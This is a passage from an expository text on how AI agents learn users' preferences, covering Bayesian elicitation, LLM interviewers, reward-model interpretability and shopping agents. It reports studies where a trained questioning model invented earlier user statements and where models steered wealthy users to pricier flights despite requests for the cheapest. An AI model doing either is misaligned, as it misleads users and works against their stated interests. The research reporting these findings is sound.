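Instability is a particular problem for active learning. An efficient learner asks about pairs that its current model cannot predict confidently, and these are often the pairs that people judge inconsistently. It also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it may spend a long time refining a model that no longer fits the person.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated these problems in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, comparing random questions with two active methods. One chooses the pair closest to its current dividing line between "yes" and "no". The other is Bayesian and tracks the uncertainty in its estimates.

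When the simulated people made mistakes mainly on near-ties, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. It also recovered well from a change in preferences when there were few attributes. But with many attributes and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse. Active learning also lost its advantage when a person's weights varied a lot from one answer to the next, or when the learner's class of models was badly wrong, such as additive weights for a person who followed a decision tree.

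These results don't contradict the theorem of Ge and colleagues, which assumes fixed weights and a correct model. They do give designers a reason to mix in some random questions and repeat a few old ones. Repeats take the person's time, but without them the agent can't find out whether the person's answers are stable.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Everyone in the kidney studies knew what the attributes were, but in chatbot training nobody has to list them. A language model converts each answer into a series of numbers, often thousands, and the reward model learns to turn them into a score. No single number has to mean anything to a person, so developers can't find out what the raters liked just by reading the weights.

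Many different preferences can also explain the same choice between whole answers. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits a preference for small classes or the liberal arts, as we would assume, but it fits a preference for names early in the alphabet just as well. Nothing in a Bradley–Terry model favours the more sensible explanation. Two chatbot answers may differ in thousands of ways, so raters never judge a swap of one attribute for another in isolation.

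Several recent projects try to recover readable attributes from the data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that rewrites the numbers for each answer as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They then describe the features in words and pick out those that predict raters' choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what the reward models could predict. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts, such as whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers, were enough to explain much of what the reward models could predict.

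The attributes that matter most vary with the raters. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits additive weights to 50 discovered features. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the features with the largest positive weights were educational content and clearly separated sections. In SHP, a dataset from Reddit, expressing surprise had the largest weight.

Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. A developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted votes would have had no reason to relabel them.

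Other researchers examine the reward model's internal features or summarise the data in sentences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one feature that responds to calculations and programming, and another that responds to ethical matters such as privacy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) turns a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles.

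All these methods find attributes that correlate with raters' choices, but those attributes may not be the reasons for the choices. If detailed answers are usually long, a weight on length may reflect a preference for detail. A chatbot that learns to pad its answers would then score well without giving raters the detail they want. To distinguish a preference for length from a preference for detail, developers would need comparisons in which the longer answer is less detailed.

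### One person's weights from twenty choices

A small set of named attributes also makes it practical to learn what an individual wants. Twenty choices can't determine thousands of weights, but they may be enough to estimate ten usefully. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions by giving each rater separate weights on the more subjective features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues go further and have a language model propose the attributes before anyone makes a choice. The model looks at pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into ten or fifteen attributes. For films, these include emotional depth and the intensity of the action. The model then compares options on each attribute separately, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores. Each option is also described by 4,096 numbers, and a regression finds the combination of these numbers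 that best matches the scores on each attribute.

They tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made twenty choices, from which the program estimated ten weights. It predicted held-out choices correctly more often than a model with ten random combinations of the same numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

However, random combinations are easy to beat. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten combinations along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without a language model. The named attributes did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having ten sensible dimensions, whether or not they have names.

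Names let people correct the program. After each choice, some participants saw three of its conclusions, such as that they love emotional films, and could remove or change them. For dilemmas, letting people remove conclusions raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and letting them choose a different level raised it by 2.3. For films, choosing a level added 2.6 points, but removing conclusions added nothing. Even so, people who removed conclusions about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to the one based on their choices alone. An agent's designer therefore can't treat a user's approval of such a profile as proof that it predicts better.

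Chatbot answers were the hardest to describe with named attributes. Fifteen attributes, such as conciseness and clarity, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the best possible set of fifteen dimensions would have captured. For films, ten attributes captured about 15%. Much of the variation between chatbot answers may be irrelevant to what people like, but Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test the chatbot attributes on anyone's choices.

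## Language models as interviewers

Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name the attributes and then learned each person's weights from choices. A language model can also conduct the interview, asking questions in ordinary language and interpreting the replies. Most of the learners described so far began with a list of attributes from the designer and no information about which ones mattered. Because a language model was trained on so much text about how people choose flights or cars, it can guess what someone wants before they answer anything.

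*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first experiments, which had 388 participants. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled examples. GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to predict their judgments on new cases. The interviews led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and people found them no more tiring than writing a description.

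A written description of a preference can be incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a smaller role. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A separate program tracked the weight the reader gave each feature and chose the questions, which GPT-4 put into words. Each question compared two articles with two features each, so there were 990 possible questions.

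About forty people tried each version of the system and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real articles. Given the same questions and answers, the program predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did. It also learned more from the questions it chose than from GPT-4's. One person whom GPT-4 interviewed without the program complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

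### Updating beliefs after each answer

The program that Handa and colleagues used is an example of *Bayesian elicitation*. It starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible set of weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of weights that made the answer likely and lowers the others:

P(weights given answer) = P(answer given weights) × P(weights) ÷ P(answer)

The result is the *posterior*, which becomes the prior for the next question.

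Suppose an agent considers three possible sets of weights for a traveller. It asks whether they would rather have a nonstop flight without a refund or a refundable flight with a stop, and they choose the nonstop flight. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of that answer for each set of weights:

| Weight on nonstop | Weight on refundable | Probability before | Chance of choosing nonstop | Probability after |
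|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 40% | 88% | 70% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The overall chance of this answer was 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the first row's probability becomes 0.4 × 0.88 ÷ 0.5 = 0.70. The average weight on nonstop rises from 1.8 to 2.4, and the average weight on refundable falls from 1.8 to 1.2.

If the traveller later gives the opposite answer to the same question, the third row becomes the most likely, at 37%. The agent concludes that the traveller may not care much either way.

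To choose a question, the agent needs a measure of its uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible sets of weights. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's beliefs have an entropy of 1.52 bits before the question and 1.14 bits after either answer, so the question has an *expected information gain* of 0.38 bits. (When the answers would leave different amounts of uncertainty, the agent averages them by how likely each answer is.)

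The agent could instead have asked whether the traveller prefers a nonstop refundable flight to one that is neither. Almost everyone would say yes, so the expected gain is only 0.02 bits. The agent calculates the expected gain for each candidate question and asks the one with the highest gain.

Real weights can take infinitely many values, so programs usually keep a sample of possible weights and update the probability of each. They can also try to predict someone's answers to a particular set of target questions instead of learning the weights themselves. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that asks the question it expects to be most informative about those answers. It stops when the best remaining question is less than a set fraction as informative as the best first question.

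### Teaching a program what to ask

A prior can also come from other people's preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant should explain its answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions. Explanations could differ on 15 attributes, such as the level of detail, but each simulated user cared about only two to four. A simple statistical model learned which preferences go together from complete profiles of other users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system could therefore use one answer to infer preferences about attributes it never asked about.

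After five questions, the responses of an assistant using a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters scored 80.8% for agreement with the user's preferences. An eight-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions itself scored 68.5%. When two users answered the same question differently, the statistical system changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the trained language model.

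Prompting a language model to ask questions isn't enough to learn what a user wants. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which leading models tried to find out users' preferences, and 29% of the attempts led to a response that suited the user less than a generic one. Models can miss a lot when the preferences are a matter of taste. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), language models interviewed simulated clients about software, and almost every model uncovered less than 1% of the clients' unstated requirements about visual style.

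In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask better questions. They took written profiles of people's film tastes and deleted one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. They then trained the model to ask the question that would recover each missing piece. The model learned to ask about genres before directors. As in the other two studies, the users were simulated.

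### An interviewer for investors

Handa and colleagues' program accepts only answers that choose between two options. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of answers and applies it to choosing an investment portfolio.

GUIDE first uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to find out which attributes matter to the investor. The model proposes "dimensions" based on what the investor says, and each one has to correspond to measured features of the portfolios, such as volatility or fees. GUIDE can then ask the investor to compare two portfolios or two dimensions, or ask about a possible rule. It calculates the expected information gain of every candidate question, so it can compare questions of different types. It measures uncertainty about how the portfolios rank, because two sets of weights that rank them identically lead to the same recommendation.

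Investors can also answer in their own words. The language model scores each statement on every dimension, and the program uses the scores to update its beliefs, much as it does after a comparison.

Some statements don't fit an additive utility. An investor who says "nothing above 40% risk" won't accept 41% in return for lower fees. GUIDE stores such statements as rules. A hard rule excludes every portfolio that breaks it, while a soft one makes weights that conflict with it less probable.

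GUIDE can also start with rules about groups of people, which a program extracts from a US survey of investors. For example, if people over 55 score 12 points below average on planning horizon, and 80% of them are below average, the program writes a rule to that effect with a confidence of 0.8. A developer reads each rule as an English sentence and can change or delete it before it affects anyone.

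Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, including an aggressive young one and a cautious retiree. Claude Sonnet 5 played all five, each of whom had a hidden additive utility. Each method interviewed each investor 50 times, asked 15 questions per interview and chose from the same 75 portfolios. The table gives the average regret:

| Method | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
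|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, with survey rules | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, with survey rules and discovery of dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, with all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute GUIDE's early lead to both the survey rules and the discovery of dimensions. But the rules made no difference on their own. They may have helped discovery work, but every version tested with discovery also had the rules, so the tests can't show whether they did.

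The extra question types hardly helped in the first five questions and did harm after that. Full GUIDE's regret doubled between the fifth and fifteenth questions, while the version that asked only for comparisons kept improving. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a less-used type disturbed estimates that were already good. In normal use, GUIDE would stop once its ranking had settled.

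The setup of the comparison with Handa and colleagues' method also gave GUIDE an advantage. The older method ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a much smaller model than Claude Opus 4.7. It also had to describe each portfolio by ten yes/no features, while the investors' hidden utilities depended on the measured features that GUIDE uses.

GUIDE's lead over language models working alone is less clear. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors, but Tiwari and colleagues describe it only as competitive for the other three.

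### Asking a language model before asking the person

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to estimate what a new user wants before observing any choices. Utility has no natural unit, so a language model has difficulty stating a utility weight directly. They instead ask it about trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a particular traveller would pay to save an hour. If its estimate is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so the program gives an extra minute half as much negative weight as an extra franc. The program centres the prior on these weights, adds a fixed amount of uncertainty around them, and updates the prior as the person makes choices.

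They tested the method on seven datasets of real people's choices. One recorded actual trips in London, and the others came from surveys with hypothetical options. The next table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for 100 people per dataset, before the program had seen any of their choices. The profile contained facts such as age, income or the purpose of a trip.

| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model predicts directly, with profile | Language-model prior, no profile | Language-model prior, with profile |
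|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 |

With a profile, the language-model prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains somewhat overstate its benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets. Random guessing would have been right 35% of the time on the Swiss dataset and 25% on the London one.

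Arcanjo and colleagues then asked how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. They measured quality by *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. By this measure, the prior matched one built from a survey of between about 6 people, for Chinese car buyers, and 38, for beer drinkers. By accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer, where it matched a survey of 65. A company that can survey 50 customers would therefore usually get a better prior by doing so.

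Most of the prior's value came from the language model's information about the task rather than the person. On five of the seven datasets, the prior was worth about as many surveyed people without the person's profile as with it. Adding the profile lowered accuracy on four datasets, although only the drop for credit cards was statistically significant. Knowing that someone is 50 and earns $40,000 evidently does little to help the model predict which credit card they want.

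All seven datasets are public, so the language model may have read published estimates of the same trade-offs. It might know less about a new kind of product, where a company would most need such a prior.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range for each trade-off, as a measure of its uncertainty. The ranges were far too narrow. On the Swiss data, the program barely learned from people's choices when its prior used these ranges. After six choices, its log-loss had fallen only from 0.883 to 0.842, while with the fixed amount of uncertainty it fell from 0.853 to 0.624. The ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before the program learned as quickly. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't solve the problem, because the answers varied much less than travellers do. An agent that trusted the model's stated ranges would keep acting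 on its first guess even as the user's choices contradicted it.

### Turning a conversation into rules

GUIDE and Agentic-Priors both turn what they learn into numbers. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that writes rules in plain English instead. CLIPR is meant for agents that make many small decisions, such as a household robot.

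CLIPR starts with about ten example requests, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", and several acceptable responses to each. A language model looks for attributes on which the responses differ, such as temperature, and asks about those still unclear from the conversation. After at most ten questions, it writes a numbered list of rules, which the agent applies to later requests.

The agent also tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If its accuracy falls unusually far below the past average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

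The rules are easy to read, so a user can spot mistakes in them. In one published excerpt, the agent asks whether the user prefers hot or cold drinks with a meal. The user answers "Cold, always", and CLIPR writes "Always serve drinks cold." The rule omits the condition about meals, so an agent that followed it would also serve the user's morning coffee cold.

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with Li and colleagues' method, which keeps the interview transcript in the language model's context and writes no rules. They also tested a language model that saw the example requests with the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the preferences of a simulated user, averaged over four language models:

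| Task | CLIPR | Interview transcript | Examples with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 83.3 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
| Tidying a house | 47.8 | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| Fetching objects | 67.1 | 60.3 | 27.4 |

CLIPR received feedback on its decisions after the interview, which the transcript method did not. Its gain may therefore come partly from those corrections, and not only from using rules instead of transcripts.

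In a study with 30 people, CLIPR made the right choice in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations, compared with 69.5% for the transcript. In unfamiliar situations the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is disappointing, since one would expect general rules to help most in new situations. Nearly all participants agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

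Rules that one language model wrote often worked well with another, so a user could change agents without repeating the interview. CLIPR also needed up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, a method that learns from every correction. However, CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable, and it can't record how certain each rule is.

### A formal model or a transcript

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways for an agent to store the preferences a user states, including numerical vectors and text in the prompt. Text is the simplest to use, because the agent just keeps the conversation in the language model's context and the model infers what it implies for each decision.

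The best evidence against relying on the text alone comes from tests in which both approaches had the same information. Handa and colleagues' program beat GPT-4 when both were given the same answers. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, a language model given a person's past choices in its context never predicted significantly better than the updated prior, and on four datasets it fell further behind as it saw more choices. But GPT-4 is an old model, and Arcanjo and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B partly because it is cheap to run. GUIDE's narrower lead over Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that the best models of late 2026 may be much better at this.

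Better language models wouldn't remove every problem with text, because people don't say how much weight they give each feature. Handa and colleagues asked participants to rank the ten features by importance and tried two ways of converting the ranks into weights, but neither predicted people's choices well.

A formal model is also easier to correct. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' system, a user's edits become a second prior, and the program looks for weights that fit both the edits and the choices, so one careless edit doesn't erase what the choices showed. GUIDE lets a developer see which dimensions put the recommended portfolio ahead of the runner-up. But a readable name can still mislead. In one of GUIDE's examples, a higher weight on the "risk tolerance" dimension favours portfolios with less risk.

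The main advantage of text is that it can include things nobody planned for. When GPT-4 made the predictions, Handa and colleagues found that open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons. Their own program couldn't use the answers because it had a fixed list of ten features. GUIDE can add dimensions during the conversation, but it rejects any that don't correspond to a measured feature of the portfolios. If an investor doesn't want to own shares in a former employer and the catalogue doesn't list each portfolio's holdings, GUIDE can't record that. A transcript would at least preserve it, and an agent could look up the holdings before buying.

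An interview can also miss what matters for a decision, however the agent stores the answers. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews reveal people's traits but not how they make decisions. Simulated users hide this problem, because a language model playing an investor with known preference weights can describe those weights when asked. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative one, the language model they had trained to ask questions began inventing earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

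## An agent that learns from choices compared with one that follows instructions

Unlike simulated users, real people have to find their own words for what they want. Ellis and Huang measured how much is lost when they do this by having the same people both show an agent what they wanted and describe it in words.

### Thirteen choices and a prompt

The participants were US adults, recruited online in early 2026. They first made thirteen choices, each between two lotteries that offered money prizes with stated probabilities. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they made thirteen new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to judge the agents. An agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so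 they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose prompts were uninformative (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, which left 267. For each person, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the old ones, and another predicted them from the prompt. The table also includes several variations:

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
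|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All thirteen choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the thirteen choices | 75% |

Claude could predict nearly two-thirds of the choices without knowing anything about the person. The prompt raised that by six percentage points, and the person's choices raised it by nine. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder questions. On easy questions, one lottery was clearly better, so the answers revealed little about anyone's tastes.

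The economic model in the last row describes a person's aversion to risk with a single number and allows for random mistakes. Given the same thirteen choices, it did as well as Claude. The advantage of choices over instructions therefore doesn't depend on having a language model interpret the choices, at least where economists already have a suitable compact model.

### Why the prompts did worse

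Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in thirteen choices. The participants' descriptions contained less of it and were shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's. Participants used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

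However, Claude wrote its prompts from the choices alone, so this test can't show whether a better writer could have told the agent something that the choices left out. Models can write poor prompts too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it scored 71% with its own prompts, no better than with people's, and 74% with Claude's. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that people differ greatly in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their goals.

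Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and takes the $30. They then choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and take the chance of $40. Each choice seems reasonable, but together they contradict *expected utility theory*, which values a lottery by adding up the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, the first choice implies

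u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40), so the person should also have preferred the 25% chance of $30. The economist Maurice Allais described such reversals in 1953. An agent that had read "I don't like risk" would get the second choice wrong.

Ellis and Huang's questions gave each person four opportunities for such a reversal. A quarter of the participants showed none, and for them the two agents did not differ significantly. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for the agent given the person's choices and by 4.1 points for the agent given their prompt. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse more often have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to put into words. But someone who picked lotteries at random would show two reversals on average, so some of these people may just have been careless in both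 their choices and their prompts.

### Which agent people trusted

The agent that learned from choices was more accurate than the agent with the prompt for 46% of people, less accurate for 28%, and equally accurate for the rest. Before making their new choices, participants picked which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Those who picked the agent with the prompt believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

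These individual differences are hard to interpret, because one answer out of thirteen changes a person's score by almost eight points. For some people, one agent probably scored higher by chance, which nobody could have predicted. A designer still shouldn't assume that users know which method suits them.

The average gap of three points is real but small, and it comes from an unusually simple domain. A lottery has only a few prizes and their probabilities, and each was summarised on screen in five statistics. If the choice were between flights that differ on twenty attributes, thirteen choices would be too few to determine many of the weights, and a person writing a prompt could leave out more. The experiment doesn't show which method's performance would drop more.

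### Copies of people with many attributes

In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) assumes the agent makes errors and examines how much they matter as the number of attributes grows. The main example is a dating platform that makes an AI clone of each user and matches people whose clones are compatible. Developers build such clones from interviews, public writing or surveys, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

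In Liang's model, a person is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute. The searcher sits at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The closer two people are, the better the match. A clone is a person's point plus a random error of variance σ² in each coordinate. The platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone. Alternatively, the searcher can meet m people at random and choose the closest, which involves no error.

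With one attribute, the best match among m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away. If σ is 0.05, the platform can't get the average distance below about 0.056, even with infinitely many candidates, because two clones can match perfectly when the people they represent don't. Meeting seventeen people therefore gives a closer match on average than searching any number of clones.

Liang proved that with enough attributes, meeting just two people works better than using the platform. In a simulation with 10,000 clones and σ² = 0.05, the platform began to do worse at about 150 attributes. With that many attributes, the combined error of two clones is typically almost four times the radius of the ball. The platform mostly finds people whose clones' errors happen to cancel the real differences.

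This result is less bad for AI agents than it sounds, for two reasons. First, meeting people hardly helps either. With 150 attributes, a randomly chosen person is 0.993 away on average, and the better of two is 0.990 away. Second, the result depends on how the model adds attributes. Everyone has to fit into the same ball however many attributes there are, so people differ less on each attribute as more are added, while a clone's error on each stays the same. The variance between people is more than six times that of a clone's error with one attribute, but less than a seventh of it with 150. If people differed as much on every new attribute as on the first, a search of 10,000 clones would still beat two meetings.

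Liang acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if only a few attributes matter, or if a few of them predict the rest. Designers of compact models hope that one of these conditions holds. Susan's robot, for example, could handle a thousand attributes because she cared about only three.

The model also covers a family that describes its ideal home to an AI system, which then judges the homes on the market with some error. Adding homes to the list has limited value for this family, but reducing the errors keeps improving the match. The errors can also give some candidates an advantage. Liang shows that a platform picks people more often when it has more data on them, even though they are no more compatible on average. Similarly, a home with a detailed listing might be picked more often than an equally good one with a short listing.

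### What sellers can learn from a buyer's agent

One way to make an agent more accurate is to tell it more about yourself, but the agent may then reveal some of this to sellers. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer's agent talk to a seller's agent about wireless headphones. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a written profile, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. In the other half, it had only a maximum budget, with orders to keep the figure secret. Another program then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay:

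| Most the buyer would pay | Average estimate from the profile agent's conversations | Average estimate from the secret-budget agent's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

For every extra dollar the buyer was willing to pay, the estimate rose by about a dollar when the agent had a profile, and by 21 cents when it had a secret budget. A seller with such estimates could charge each buyer a different price.

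The agents with profiles revealed what kind of buyer they represented by how they shopped. The student's agent asked whether it made sense to go from $50 to $90, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and didn't object to a $400 pair. When Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of occupation, lifestyle and finances from the conversations, the estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, so telling the agent not to disclose such details would not be enough. Alavi and Nozari propose turning the profile into a generic request before it reaches the seller, varying the profile between sessions, or pooling buyers so that sellers can't link a conversation to a person. All of these make the agent's service less personal or less consistent.

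The buyers were fictional, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role. The researchers decided what each buyer would pay, so the estimates show that the model interpreted the profiles much as they did. Real audiophiles may be less predictable. Even within the experiment, three different profiles of a $300 buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The secret-budget agents had no information about the buyer's tastes either, so they may have revealed less partly because they knew less. An agent that privately compared the options on a published price list, using weights learned from past choices, would not need a revealing conversation, though the seller would still see what it bought.

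A buyer's own agent can also misuse what it infers. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same request. That might be good personalisation if the user hasn't mentioned price. But even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A more precise instruction, a price limit in dollars, nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models.

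Ellis and Huang gave agents both the prompt and the choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its user

When agents buy things for people, companies and other agents try to use the records of those purchases to learn what people want. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. The hotel is the best choice for both, so the bookings look identical, and the company can't tell whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links. The same could happen if the customers booked for themselves.

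Gupta had two small OpenAI models choose products for synthetic customers with known preferences, then tried to work out from the choices which of two improvements the customers would value more. All 36 comparisons were inconclusive. They would have been inconclusive even if the models had always chosen perfectly, so the models' mistakes weren't the main problem. Gupta's statistical method was also very cautious. In a follow-up, a simple program that read the preferences directly from the models' instructions settled seven of nine comparisons.

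An agent's purchases can also reflect the underlying model's biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents often concentrate on a few products, that a product's position on the page affects their choices, and that a model update can drastically change what they buy. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents often reacted to ratings, prices and nudges three to ten times as strongly as people facing the same choices.

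Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, examines whether an observer could separate the user's tastes from the agent's. The model uses the *Luce rule*, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer menus by making the chance of choosing an option proportional to its score. The agent follows the user's scores u with probability α and its own scores v the rest of the time:

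P(x) = α × u(x) ÷ Σu + (1 − α) × v(x) ÷ Σv

Suppose the user's scores for hotels X, Y and Z are 6, 3 and 1, and the agent's are 1, 3 and 6. The agent uses the user's scores 70% of the time and its own otherwise. It then books X 45% of the time, Y 30% and Z 25%. If Z is full, it books X 54% of the time and Y 46%, so the ratio of X to Y falls from 1.5 to about 1.2. With a single set of scores the ratio would have stayed at 1.5, so the change shows that the agent is using two sets.

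Suleymanov proves that with at least four options and choices from many menus, an observer can almost always recover both sets of scores, but can't tell which belongs to the agent and which to the user. Suppose an agent has scores of 1, 3 and 6, the user has scores of 6, 3 and 1, and the agent follows the user 70% of the time. If their scores were swapped and the agent followed the user only 30% of the time, it would make each booking with the same probability as before. The observer can tell whose scores are whose by also watching the user choose. This method assumes that the user, like the agent, follows the Luce rule, choosing each option with probability proportional to its score. If real people depart from that rule, the observer may attribute the user's inconsistency to the agent.

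If an agent that learns from past purchases treats everything it bought as something the user chose, it will gradually learn its own habits and mistake them for the user's. Gupta suggests recording whether each piece of evidence is an observed action, a preference the user stated, an inference by the agent, or an outcome the user confirmed.

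## Shopping agents whose users do not yet know what they want

Gupta's records would help an agent distinguish its own habits from the user's tastes, but only if the user already has tastes. Every method so far assumes that the user does. Susan, for example, knows which shirt she prefers with a white jacket, and the robot only has to find out.

Many psychologists think that people often have no well-defined preference until somebody asks for it. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers often lack such preferences because they can process only a limited amount of information. Consumers instead construct preferences while choosing, using strategies that depend on the task. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made a similar argument in 1991.

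### Two bets in a casino

The classic evidence includes an experiment that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes one of their pairs of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
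| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

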